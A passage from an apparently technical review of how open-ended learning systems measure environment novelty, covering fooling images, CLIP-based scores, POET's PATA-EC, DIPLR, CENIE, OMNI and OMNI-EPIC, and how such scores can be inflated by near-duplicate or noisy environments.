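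*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is an early demonstration of how far a search can exploit what a network has learned. It used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures for an image classifier. The archive had one cell for each of the classifier's classes, such as "starfish" or "baseball", and a picture's performance in a cell was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that class. In each round, the search altered a stored picture at random, and the new version replaced the current picture in every cell where it scored higher.

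The researchers had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures, like those people had bred by hand on a website that used the same picture-making method. Instead, it produced patterns that people could not identify but that the classifiers labelled with high confidence. For a classifier of handwritten digits, median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations. For one trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photographs.

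Many of the pictures had some features of the class they were assigned to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so one distinctive feature can be enough for a high score. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that the classifier assigns each class a region of possible images much larger than the part its training examples occupy. The search can go deep into such a region, far from any real photograph, where high confidence is little evidence that an image shows the class.

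One defence is to train the classifier on the fooling images as a separate class. For handwritten digits this failed, even after 15 rounds of evolving new images and retraining. For photographs, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into a class it had learned from fooling images. It had learned to detect the style of the picture-making method, which recognisable and unrecognisable pictures shared. A novelty score repaired this way might penalise good environments for resembling ones that had gamed it before.

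Averaging the confidence of three classifiers with different architectures gave only partial protection. The search still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The experiment shows that a simple search using random changes can find inputs for which a network's labels completely disagree with people's judgements, and that a full archive of high scorers can consist mostly of such inputs. It doesn't measure how easily a generator could game a present-day novelty score, because these classifiers are old and the search maximised confidence in a label rather than the distance between two embeddings.

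### Novelty scores in CLIP space

Researchers now often take the embedding from a large pretrained network. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the internet to give matching images and text similar embeddings. Because such a network is trained on far more data than one search's archive contains, it should avoid some of AURORA's problems.

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP to search for artificial-life simulations, in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. Their system, ASAL, draws the state of a simulation as a picture and computes the picture's embedding. Write z_T for the embedding at time T. ASAL measures how open-ended a simulation is by comparing each picture with the most similar earlier one:

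average over T of max ⟨z_T, z_T′⟩, taken over all earlier times T′ < T

Here ⟨ , ⟩ measures similarity, so a low value means the simulation keeps producing pictures unlike its past ones. To find a varied set of simulations, ASAL compares each simulation with its nearest neighbour in the set in the same way. The Vendi score, which also measures a set's diversity, uses the similarities between all pairs. Kumar and colleagues write that their approach "outsources the subjectivity" of measuring open-endedness to the choice of embedding.

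The researchers scored all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, a rule famous for its endless variety, ranked in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the score tracks variety, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. The researchers also repeated their search for varied simulations, replacing CLIP with a different vision network and then with raw pixels. Judging by eye, they found both networks much better than pixels at producing the kind of diversity that people see.

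That comparison concerns appearance. When Kumar and colleagues arranged ASAL's patterns by their CLIP embeddings, the patterns grouped by colour and shape. This may suit artificial life researchers, who want worlds that a human observer would find varied. With training environments, though, a CLIP score could easily place the spaceship far from the warehouse, while pictures of A and C would look identical as long as the lever was out of sight.

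The simulations ASAL searches also make its novelty score somewhat harder to game. A cellular automaton can change its pictures only by changing its rules, so a new look reflects at least some difference in dynamics. Kumar and colleagues left a more flexible type of simulation out of the search for open-endedness because they suspected it was too expressive to yield meaningful structure. They also point out that the most expressive system would set every pixel of a video directly, and would be useless for their purpose. Such a system could presumably score very well with a slideshow of unrelated pictures. A language model that writes environment code is closer to this extreme than a cellular automaton is, because it can change the graphics without changing the rules.

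*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) presents ASAL++, which adds a second model that generates a new target, such as a kind of creature, from a video of the current simulation. The system then adjusts the simulation until its pictures match the target according to CLIP, and repeats the process eight times. The researchers score each simulation as 1 minus the similarity between a picture and its closest predecessor, and describe a high score as greater "visual novelty".

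The gains were small. When the model pursued only the latest target in each round, the score rose by an average of 0.009 between the first and last rounds, compared with an average score of 0.052. When it had to match the whole sequence of targets so far, the rise was 0.002, well within the margin of error. In that version the model sometimes repeated itself. Starting from "a flower", it proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

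ASAL++ optimises the match to the target and uses the novelty score only to measure the results, so these scores are not evidence of gaming. The scores also measure variety only within one simulation. Baid and colleagues judged the variety between rounds by looking at the pictures, and their experiment did not test whether a visually new pattern follows new dynamics.

Some evidence on whether distance in an embedding space matches human judgment comes from art. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines concepts into prompts for an image generator. The system scores each result by its distance from the closest earlier prompt and the closest earlier image, and shows recent scores to the language model that writes the prompts. The researchers compared several ways of choosing concepts. In long runs, random choice returned to areas already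 explored less often than a language model choosing from the same list (48% versus 72%). Yet human judges rated images from random choice as significantly less original. The judges saw images from much shorter runs, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that constantly reaching new areas of an embedding space doesn't by itself produce work that people find original.

### Measuring content and play separately

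Game level designers have tried using several measures at once to cover more than one kind of variety. In *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to generate levels for *Super Mario Bros.* They measured content diversity by comparing how often small tile patterns occur in different levels. To measure diversity of play, they had a game-playing agent attempt each level and compared the paths it took. They also recorded the share of levels the agent could complete.

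Generators selected for playability and varied content produced levels with more varied elements, but the agent took rather similar paths through them. Selecting for playability and varied play led to more varied paths, though the levels often looked alike. In one run, the average distance between paths was about 89 for a generator trained on all three measures, but only about 55 for generators selected for varied content but not varied play. This comes close to showing directly that a content score can rise while much of the variety in play is missing.

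To address this, the researchers optimised all three measures together and kept a range of generators with different trade-offs. They summarised each set of generators by its *hypervolume*, which grows as the set offers better and more varied trade-offs among the three measures. The hypervolume averaged 0.52 with both kinds of diversity, 0.30 with play diversity alone and 0.28 with content diversity alone. Some advantage was expected, since only the first method optimised everything the hypervolume measures, but the size of the gap shows that neither kind of diversity was a good substitute for the other.

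Paths through a level are closer than tile patterns to what a learner must do, but they aren't the same as skills. If the same pit appears at different heights, the agent's paths differ even though it makes the same jump. Failure may also add variety, because an agent that dies early leaves a different path from one that finishes. In that run, the generator with the most varied play made levels that the agent could complete only 70% of the time. All the paths also came from a single agent, so they can't show whether two levels it plays the same way would separate a weak player from a strong one.

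## Novelty measured by how agents perform

Testing several agents can reveal more about an environment than testing one, because agents that did badly elsewhere may do well in an environment that requires a new skill. Enhanced POET, which generates obstacle courses for walking robots, bases its novelty score on this effect. Its predecessor, POET, compared the parameters of the courses instead.

### POET

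*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses while training simulated robots to cross them. Each course has its own walker, a two-legged robot that moves from left to right in two dimensions. A small neural network turns 24 sensor readings into commands for the motors in the walker's hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using force, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

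Eight numbers describe a course. Six are the lower and upper limits for stump height, gap width and step height, and the other two are the number of steps and the roughness of the ground. The program draws the size of each obstacle at random between the limits and stores the random seed so that it can rebuild the same course.

POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker, then keeps repeating three operations:

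1. Train each walker on its own course. The training method tests 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and moves the network's weights towards the copies that scored well.
2. Create new courses at regular intervals. Any course whose walker scores at least 200 can be a parent. POET makes 512 altered copies of the parents and tests each copy with its parent's walker. It rejects a copy if the walker scores below 50 or above 300, ranks the rest by novelty, and adds the most novel ones.
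3. Transfer walkers between courses. POET tests the walkers from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. The best of them replaces the current walker if it scores higher.

The range from 50 to 300 is POET's *minimal criterion*, a learnability filter similar to the minimum standard in minimal criteria novelty search. POET scores novelty with the novelty search formula. It describes each course by its list of parameters, measures the straight-line distance between these lists, and sets k = 5.

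The five nearest courses can be active or archived. The main experiment kept 20 courses active and retired the oldest to make room for new ones.

POET produced courses that were hard to learn in any other way. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three of them, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles to avoid falling. A curriculum that raised the obstacles step by step towards a target course often worked for the easiest class of target but fell well short on the two harder classes. POET also relied on transfer, making about 18,900 attempts per run to find a better walker for a course, about half of which succeeded. With transfer switched off, it solved no courses in the hardest class. But no experiment removed the novelty ranking, so its contribution is unknown.

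### What parameter distance rewards

An invented example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose the archive holds one course, with gaps up to 2.0 units wide and stumps up to 0.4 high. After a few mutations, POET has two candidates. One has gaps up to 3.2 wide, which the walker's normal stride still covers. The other has stumps up to 0.8 high, and the walker has to learn to lift its legs differently. The first candidate is 1.2 from the archived course and the second is only 0.4 away, so the course that needs no new gait ranks higher for novelty.

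This happens because the formula adds up changes in raw units. One mutation changes a gap limit by 0.4 and a stump limit by 0.2, so a step in gap width counts twice as much, regardless of how much harder it makes the course for the walker. The minimal criterion may not help either, because its upper bound is 300 points and a walker solves a course at 230. POET can therefore admit a course that the parent's walker has already solved.

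Parameter distance can also miss real differences. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) point out in *Generalization through Diversity* that two courses with almost identical parameters can be very different, because chance determines the actual obstacles. If gaps can be anywhere from 0 to 8 units wide, one seed may produce a row of narrow gaps and another a row of wide ones, even though the parameter distance between the two courses is zero.

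A second course may be worth adding even when one gait works on both courses, because a walker may learn that gait only on the second. In one POET run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET added a course with small stumps, where a copy of this walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further training. The crouching walker never stood up and reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

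### Ranking the agents

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced parameter distance with a measure called PATA-EC, short for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization". They illustrate the idea with a robot that walks with one leg raised. On flat ground this wastes energy and the robot comes last, but among high stumps it comes first. A new environment is interesting, on this view, if it changes the order in which agents rank. The calculation has four steps:

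1. Run every agent, active or archived, in the environment and record the scores.
2. Clip the scores at a lower and an upper bound, so that differences between agents that fail outright, or between agents that are already competent, don't count.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between this list of ranks and the lists for other environments. The novelty score is again the average distance to the five nearest.

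The three warehouse environments show the difference this makes. Suppose four agents try A, its spaceship copy B and the hidden-lever version C. The scores are invented, and the clipping bounds are 50 and 300:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in A | 250 | 180 | 90 | 20 |
| Score in B | 245 | 185 | 95 | 15 |
| Score in C | 40 | 210 | 60 | 120 |
| Rank value in A and B | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
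| Rank value in C | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 |

Clipping raises three of the scores (15, 20 and 40) to 50 but doesn't change the order. The agents rank in the same order in A and B, so the distance between A and B is 0. The distance between A and C is √(1² + 0.33² + 0² + 0.67²), or about 1.25. Agent 1 might be very good at heading straight for the plate, which fails in C, while agent 4 wanders and sometimes finds the lever. PATA-EC correctly treats B as a repeat and C as new, the opposite of the text embedding's result in the earlier example.

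### Experiments with Enhanced POET

Wang and colleagues first tested PATA-EC on the original courses, where it produced the same diversity and difficulty as parameter distance but needed 82.4% more training steps. They consider this a good result because researchers had designed the original descriptor for these courses, whereas PATA-EC needs no knowledge of the terrain. But they classified courses by their parameters, such as whether stumps could be at least 2.4 units high. They did not check whether PATA-EC is unaffected by parameter changes that leave the gait the same.

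PATA-EC's main advantage is that it works when there is no short list of parameters to compare. In Enhanced POET, a second neural network generates the landscape by setting the ground height at each horizontal position. This network can grow during the run and can, in theory, produce any landscape. A full run lasted 60,000 iterations and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

The researchers picked 15 landscapes from early, middle and late stages of five runs. Two standard training methods, given as much computation as Enhanced POET had used, solved none of the late landscapes when trained on them directly. Training on ground that gradually changed from flat to its final shape was also far less successful than Enhanced POET. Enhanced POET therefore kept finding hard landscapes that its agents could learn to cross, but their difficulty doesn't guarantee that they were varied.

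The agents' performance on each other's landscapes is better evidence of variety. No agent could solve most of the first 80 landscapes that one run created and solved, and agents often failed even on landscapes older than their own. This suggests that different landscapes required different skills. But each agent trained on a fixed landscape, and some may have learned its details instead of a general way of walking. Training can also cause failure to transfer, as it did in the jumping game.

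### Counting environments created and solved

Enhanced POET also introduced a measure of progress over a whole run, the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved*, or ANNECS. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When the generator creates it, it passes the minimal criterion against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

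The first condition excludes environments that existing agents find too easy, and the second excludes impossible ones. In the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to courses that allowed only a few types of obstacle. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. The two systems differ in their landscapes, novelty measure and transfer rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much PATA-EC contributed.

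ANNECS can count near-copies as new because neither of its conditions compares a new environment with earlier ones. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) therefore overstates what ANNECS measures when it describes it as "the amount of interesting new content" that a system generates. If the best agent can barely jump a gap of 3.0 units, a gap of 3.1 may be too hard at first and solvable after more training. The same can then happen at 3.2, and each step adds one to the count. Two near-copies that appear in the same round can also both count, since no agent has mastered either yet. A later variant, ANNECS-OMNI, adds a foundation model's judgment of whether the task is interesting.

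### How the ranking can mislead

PATA-EC is sensitive to noise. If agents 2 and 3 had scored 131 and 130 in one run of A, then 129 and 132 in a second, they would have swapped ranks. Each of their rank values would have changed by a third, making the distance between the two runs √(2/9), or about 0.47. That is more than a third of the distance between A and C, even though the environment is the same in both runs.

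In a larger population, a single swap matters less. With 40 agents, it produces a distance of about 0.04, out of a maximum of about 3.7. But if an environment's outcome depends entirely on luck, the ranking is random, and two random rankings of 40 agents are typically about 2.6 apart. A generator could therefore get high novelty scores by making its environments more random, as long as they still passed the minimal criterion.

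Noise was a problem for POET's transfers. The original rule let a challenger take over a course after winning a single comparison. Wang and colleagues instead required a challenger to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. The share of agents replaced fell from 50% to 22%, and POET reached the same difficulty with about 80% of the computation. Many of the earlier replacements had probably been due to luck. PATA-EC has no comparable safeguard, and transfer may make its noise problem worse by filling the population with near-identical agents whose ranking is largely due to chance.

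The novelty score also depends on which agents are in the population. If the population contained only agents 2 and 3, A and C would be at distance 0, because agent 2 beats agent 3 in both. C would still require the lever, but you couldn't tell from the agents' ranks. Even with all four agents, the distance wouldn't reflect a change that lowered every agent's score but kept their order. If no agent ever pulled the lever, C would look like any other environment where every agent fails, and the minimal criterion would reject it.

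New graphics can still raise the score if some agents depend on the old ones. Suppose agent 1 had learned to look for a red crate and scored only 60 in B, where the crate is blue. Its rank would drop from first to third, and the distance between A and B would rise from 0 to about 0.82. POET's experiments don't test this weakness because its walkers sense the ground with rangefinders and never see colours, but the weakness would matter for agents that learn from images or text.

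Finally, PATA-EC requires many runs. A full comparison of 200 environments and their 200 agents takes 40,000 runs, and adding one more environment with its agent takes another 401. POET already does some of these runs when it tests transfers between active environments. PATA-EC also needs a population of agents to rank, which a system that trains a single learner doesn't have.

### Comparing what one learner does

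In *unsupervised environment design*, one learner usually trains on levels that another program selects. Many methods choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the learner's actual score. Li and colleagues object that two high-regret levels can be nearly the same, so training on one makes the other redundant. Their method, DIPLR, also compares what the learner does in each level.

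DIPLR runs the current learner in every level and records the states it visits and the actions it takes there. It then compares two levels by the Wasserstein distance between their records, which is the smallest average distance the points in one record must move to match the other. A new level's diversity score is its distance from the most similar stored level. DIPLR combines this score with regret to decide which levels to keep and which to train on.

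The researchers compared DIPLR with PLR, a method that generates levels at random and replays those with high regret. On eight unfamiliar mazes, DIPLR did more than 20% better on their overall measures of performance. Using diversity without regret matched or beat PLR in the mazes and beat it on five of six test courses for a walking robot. These gains are more informative than a rise in the diversity score, because the test levels were not used to calculate that score.

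Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, raise two objections to DIPLR. Comparing pairs of levels takes a lot of computation, and the distances cover only the levels currently in storage, so a level can look novel even if the learner has seen many like it before. They argue that PATA-EC has a similar gap, because a new ranking of agents doesn't show that any agent encountered an unfamiliar situation.

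Their method, CENIE, compares each new level with a record of the learner's recent experience. It fits a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the state–action pairs in that record. This gives a density p(s, a) that is high for familiar pairs and low for unfamiliar ones. For a run of T steps in a new level, the novelty score is:

novelty = −(1/T) Σ log p(sₜ, aₜ)

Levels with average log densities of −2 and −6 score 2 and 6, respectively. CENIE drops the oldest pairs as new ones arrive, so a situation the learner hasn't encountered for a long time can count as novel again. This is deliberate, because neural networks tend to forget skills they are no longer trained on.

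Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to PLR and to ACCEL, which makes small edits to earlier levels, and gave novelty and regret equal weight. In the mazes, ACCEL improved on all eight tests and PLR on seven. In a much larger maze, PLR's success rate rose from under 10% to nearly 50%, but ACCEL gained little. On 20 simulated Formula One tracks, the average score was 392 for PLR, 499 for DIPLR and 553 for PLR with CENIE. Novelty alone is not a reliable replacement for regret. It scored 465 on the tracks, but when combined with ACCEL it did worse than regret for the walking robot.

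Wider coverage doesn't always mean better learning. In the walking experiments, CENIE raised the share of state–action space that learners covered from 43.4% to 55.3% with PLR, and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. The ACCEL learners covered less than the PLR learners but did better on unfamiliar courses. The researchers suggest that ACCEL benefits from increasing difficulty gradually. CENIE also led ACCEL to train on harder courses, so some of the gain from adding CENIE may come from difficulty rather than variety.

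Both DIPLR and CENIE can miss the novelty of a task that the learner doesn't yet know how to approach. A learner trained in A will push the box straight to the plate in C, going through nearly the same states and actions as before, so C will look familiar to both methods until the learner happens to find the lever. CENIE's pairs also leave out rewards and what each action leads to, so a change in either counts only once it changes where the learner goes or what it does. *TRACED* (2025), a later method, accounts for transitions when estimating regret.

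Whether B looks new depends on how the system represents states. If a state is the position of the robot and the box, A and B produce the same pairs, but if it is a raw image, almost every pair in B is unfamiliar. For the car races, Teoh and colleagues used features that a neural network extracts from the image, which should remove some irrelevant detail but is not guaranteed to. They acknowledge that CENIE is vulnerable to the "noisy TV problem", in which unpredictable but useless observations keep looking new. For example, a warehouse with flickering wallpaper could score high indefinitely. They used CENIE to choose among levels that were random or slightly edited, and did not test a generator that optimised the score directly.

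### Environments for language-model agents

Generators of environments for language-model agents mostly use simpler measures. In their survey of such environments, Li and colleagues describe methods that filter out similar tasks and methods that track which tools and types of task a collection covers. Neither requires running an agent, and a count of tools can be misleading. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) compares two ways of repeatedly changing a simulated online shop. A language model working from free-form instructions added an average of 21.0 new tools per series of changes, while a method that planned changes on a graph added 10.8. But the graph method's series overlapped less, with an average Jaccard distance (1 minus the share of tools that two series have in common) of 0.976, compared with 0.867 for the language model.

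Zhu and colleagues come closer to measuring what agents have to do. For each of their 200 environments, they collected 40 attempts, half from a small model and half from a stronger one. A third model, GPT-5, divided each attempt into abilities such as identifying the target's position, and merged abilities that meant the same thing. This produced a profile of each environment and a list of 72 core abilities across the collection. Their method then adds environments one at a time, choosing the one with the largest value of:

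gain = λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

Redundancy is the similarity to the closest profile already selected. Conflict is high when training on two environments would push the model's weights in opposing directions. The λs set how much each term counts.

Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities, and training on those 30 gave better results than training on all 200. This is direct evidence that much of the larger collection was redundant or harmful to the learner. In the warehouse, C's profile would include the lever if either model found it, so including a stronger model makes missing it less likely. The profiles still depend on GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 labelled "find the crate" and "locate the box" as different abilities, B would appear to add something new.

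The conflict term can also change with how the environments are presented. Zhu and colleagues built two versions of the same set of environments, one with text observations and one with images. Training one model on all the environments, instead of a separate model for each, lowered performance by 1.3% with text and by 10.7% with images. Weight updates also conflicted more in the image version, even though the task rules were the same.

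## Interestingness judged by a foundation model

Ranking a whole population of agents on every new environment takes a lot of computation. A foundation model can be used to judge how interesting a task is from its description, in a single query and before any learner has trained on it. It also has background knowledge that no distance formula contains, such as that "gather wood" and "collect wood" mean the same thing. OMNI uses such a model to choose among existing tasks, and OMNI-EPIC uses one to decide which newly written environments to train on.

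### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI gives each task a sampling weight, which determines how often the learner practises it. The weight starts from learning progress. At regular intervals, the system tests the learner on every task and corrects its success rate for luck. If the learner succeeds at rate t and an agent acting at random succeeds at rate r, the corrected rate is (t − r)/(1 − r). The system keeps a running average of this rate, and a second average that lags behind the first, and transforms both with the function

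f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two transformed averages. The transform magnifies changes at low success rates, so a gap between 5% and 10% counts about 28 times as much as a gap between 90% and 95%. Since the direction of the change doesn't matter, a task the learner is forgetting also gets more practice.

The system then uses the judge to sort the tasks:

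1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
2. It tells the model that the learner does the interesting tasks well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are boring.
3. It labels those tasks boring and goes back to step 1, until every task has a label.

For example, once "collect wood" counts as interesting, the model should label "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring and a different task, such as "place table", as the next interesting one.

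Finally, the system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks all showed the same learning progress, this would raise the interesting tasks' share of practice from 14% to over 99%. A useful task that the model mislabels as boring therefore almost disappears from training, and a duplicate that it labels interesting keeps its full weight.

### Tests with planted duplicates

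Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI mainly in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. They took 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They diluted these with 90 numerical repeats, such as making three stone pickaxes, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. The hard tasks were placeholders that the learner failed by assumption. The researchers also ran tests in BabyAI, a grid world where the learner follows written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

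| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress only | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

Crafter had only 15 interesting tasks, so at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OMNI's learner mastered there must have been numerical repeats. The learner had hardly practised these repeats, yet it mastered more of them than the learner that had spent much of its training on them. This supports the researchers' assumption that collecting one piece of wood and collecting several are largely the same skill.

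But the researchers had added the repeats themselves, using the simple rule of putting a number in front of the object. Their prompt for the judge, GPT-3, included worked examples of that rule. In one, the learner could already collect wood, and the sample answers marked "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as boring. Results with GPT-3 were almost indistinguishable from those with a hand-written list of the interesting tasks. The experiment therefore shows that removing known repeats helps the learner, and that GPT-3 can apply a rule demonstrated in its prompt. It doesn't cover variants that a generator finds for itself, which may not follow any rule in the prompt.

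In shorter runs, Zhang and colleagues tried two other kinds of duplicate task. The first replaced verbs with synonyms, so that "collect wood" also appeared as "gather wood", "harvest wood" and so on. GPT-3 labelled the renamed tasks boring, which was correct by the standard of formal equivalence because their conditions for success were identical. But the learner knew no English and had to learn every verb separately. With GPT-3's labels it learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. With a hand-written rule that treated the synonyms as interesting, it learned 389. When the researchers explained in the prompt that the learner saw synonyms as completely different tasks, GPT-3 changed its labels and the number rose to 393.

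This is good evidence that a judge can recognise simple renaming, the trick that most easily inflates a text-based novelty score. It also shows that the judge's verdict depends on the information about the learner in the prompt. But the count of learned tasks included every synonym, so learning vocabulary raised it as much as learning to play.

The second kind of duplicate combined two familiar tasks, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The researchers compared GPT-3 with a distance-based judge, which grouped task descriptions by their embeddings and called a task boring if it fell in the same cluster as an interesting one. The two judges did equally well on numerical repeats alone, but GPT-3 did significantly better once combined tasks were added. The researchers' explanation is that an embedding can place the compound sentence far from both of its parts, although a learner that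 can do each part has little to learn from doing both. The foundation model was harder to mislead than the distance measure in this comparison, but people had again written the duplicates.

The other two settings provide less evidence about duplicates. In BabyAI, the researchers merged tasks that differed only in the object or its colour before giving them to the judge. "Go to a blue ball" and "go to a red key" counted as one task, so the test left out some of the surface variations that are easiest to generate. OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but the average success rate over all 1,364 tasks stayed below 1%.

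In AI2-THOR, where the number of possible tasks is unlimited, GPT-4 proposed new tasks instead of sorting a fixed list. The two comparison systems drew random combinations of conditions, such as a sliced loaf and a potato in the sink, and most of these were too hard. OMNI's large advantage therefore shows that GPT-4 proposes more learnable tasks than a random procedure does, but not that it recognises which tasks are new. In one published example, the learner could already find an apple, a knife and a potato, and one of GPT-4's three suggestions was to find the coffee machine. A learner that works from images has to learn what a coffee machine looks like, but otherwise it follows the same procedure of looking around until the named object comes into view.

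### How OMNI-EPIC works

OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, combines this idea with environments written as code. The learner is a simulated wheeled robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Each round has six steps:

1. *Retrieval.* The system picks a task from the archive at random and finds the tasks most similar to it, five that learners have solved and five that they have failed. It measures similarity with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns each task's description and code into one embedding.
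2. *Proposal.* Claude 3 Opus reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. *Code writing.* The same model turns the description into a program that contains the simulated world, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and a test for success.
4. *Second judgment.* The system retrieves the ten archived tasks most similar to the new one. GPT-4o compares them with the new task and decides whether it is interesting. If not, the system discards it.
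5. *Training.* The robot trains for two million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task that it has already solved.
6. *Success check.* The test from step 3 determines whether the robot has succeeded. If it has failed, a model revises the environment and the robot tries again. After a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

The second judgment compensates for the first, in which the model that proposes tasks has only ten archived examples in its prompt and may unknowingly repeat something else in the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare the second step to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to check that it is new. They also argue that a model can often evaluate an idea more easily than it can produce one.

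To show what the system produces over a longer run, the researchers ran 200 iterations without training any robots and assumed that every task would be solved. The run started from three seed tasks with no moving objects and went on to produce ball games with moving targets, deliveries, drawbridge-like mechanisms with buttons and levers, and courses with moving platforms. Some tasks formed clusters, and the researchers themselves describe the tasks in these clusters as variations of each other. In one cluster, the robot always has to fetch something and bring it back, but the surroundings, the number of objects and the time limit change. The researchers argue that such variations could help to train robust agents, but, as with recolouring, being useful for practice doesn't necessarily make them new tasks.

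The assumption that every task is solvable also affects this run. According to the prompt, the robot cannot lift or carry objects, but one task requires it to retrieve a ball by carrying it, because the ball is described as too heavy to push all the way. In a run with real training, the robot would probably have failed this task, and the failure would have informed later proposals.

The researchers also carried out five shorter runs with training. In the one they describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o judged one further task uninteresting. GPT-4o therefore approved 22 of 23 proposals, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the proposals were new or GPT-4o was lenient.

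### Measuring diversity and progress

Faldor and colleagues measured diversity by cell coverage. They embedded each task's description and code, reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, whether or not those directions relate to skills.

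The researchers compared OMNI-EPIC with two simpler versions, one without an archive and one without a notion of interestingness. To make the latter, they removed the request for interesting tasks from the generator's prompt and skipped the second judgment. In three long runs of each version with simulated learning, OMNI-EPIC covered significantly more cells than either simpler version.

The main result used 50 intervals along each axis, or 2,500 cells for about 200 tasks. On a grid this fine, a near-copy can fill a new cell by moving a fiftieth of the way along one axis. OMNI-EPIC's advantage also held on coarser grids, down to ten intervals per axis, which makes it less likely that tiny differences explain it. But each version was run only three times. Two sets of three results can be ordered in only 20 ways, so even if every OMNI-EPIC run beat every run of a simpler version, an exact test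 could not give a p-value below 0.05. In the shorter runs with training, the differences in coverage also favored OMNI-EPIC but were not always significant, which the researchers attribute to the length of the runs.

The second comparison also can't show how much the judge contributed, because it removed the judge and changed the generator's prompt at the same time. In the run described above, the judge rejected only one proposal, so the prompt change may well have had the larger effect.

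Faldor and colleagues introduced ANNECS-OMNI to measure progress. It adds a third condition to the two in ANNECS, Enhanced POET's progress measure. A foundation model must rate the task as interesting compared with the tasks already solved. In five runs with training, OMNI-EPIC's score kept rising and was significantly higher than those of the two simpler versions. The researchers call this "a new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms.

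For OMNI-EPIC, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave the same result, so the added condition excluded nothing. Faldor and colleagues conclude that all the tasks its robots learned were interesting. But a foundation model had already approved each of those tasks before training. If models tend to approve the same kinds of duplicate, those duplicates can pass both times, and each one will raise the measure of progress. The added condition also gives OMNI-EPIC an advantage over the version without a judge, since only OMNI-EPIC has already filtered its tasks by a similar standard. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because OMNI-EPIC also did significantly better on plain ANNECS, which doesn't use a model's judgment of interestingness.

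Smaller comparisons support other parts of the design. When the generator received random archive tasks as examples instead of similar ones, the robot learned only 5 tasks. When it received no failed examples, the robot learned 7, and the system kept producing tasks similar to ones that had already failed. The second judgment was apparently still in place, so it must have accepted some of these near-repeats. Trying them again may have been reasonable, because the earlier failures came partly from faulty rewards or badly built environments. None of these comparisons planted known duplicates among the proposals to measure directly how often the judge misses them.

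Faldor and colleagues are fairly careful about what the system has shown. In a 2024 abstract, they wrote that OMNI-EPIC "can endlessly create" learnable and interesting environments, but they changed this to "has the potential to" in the later version. They accept that some environments may resemble ones in the models' training data, but reply that such environments would still be useful and that they could not find the same ones online. This reply doesn't address whether the system repeats its own earlier tasks under new descriptions.

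### When approval means that a task is new

It is tempting to reason that a task must be new because the judge approved it. This follows only if four things are true:

- The judge applies the standard of novelty that a knowledgeable person would apply.
- The text that the judge reads matches the environment that runs.
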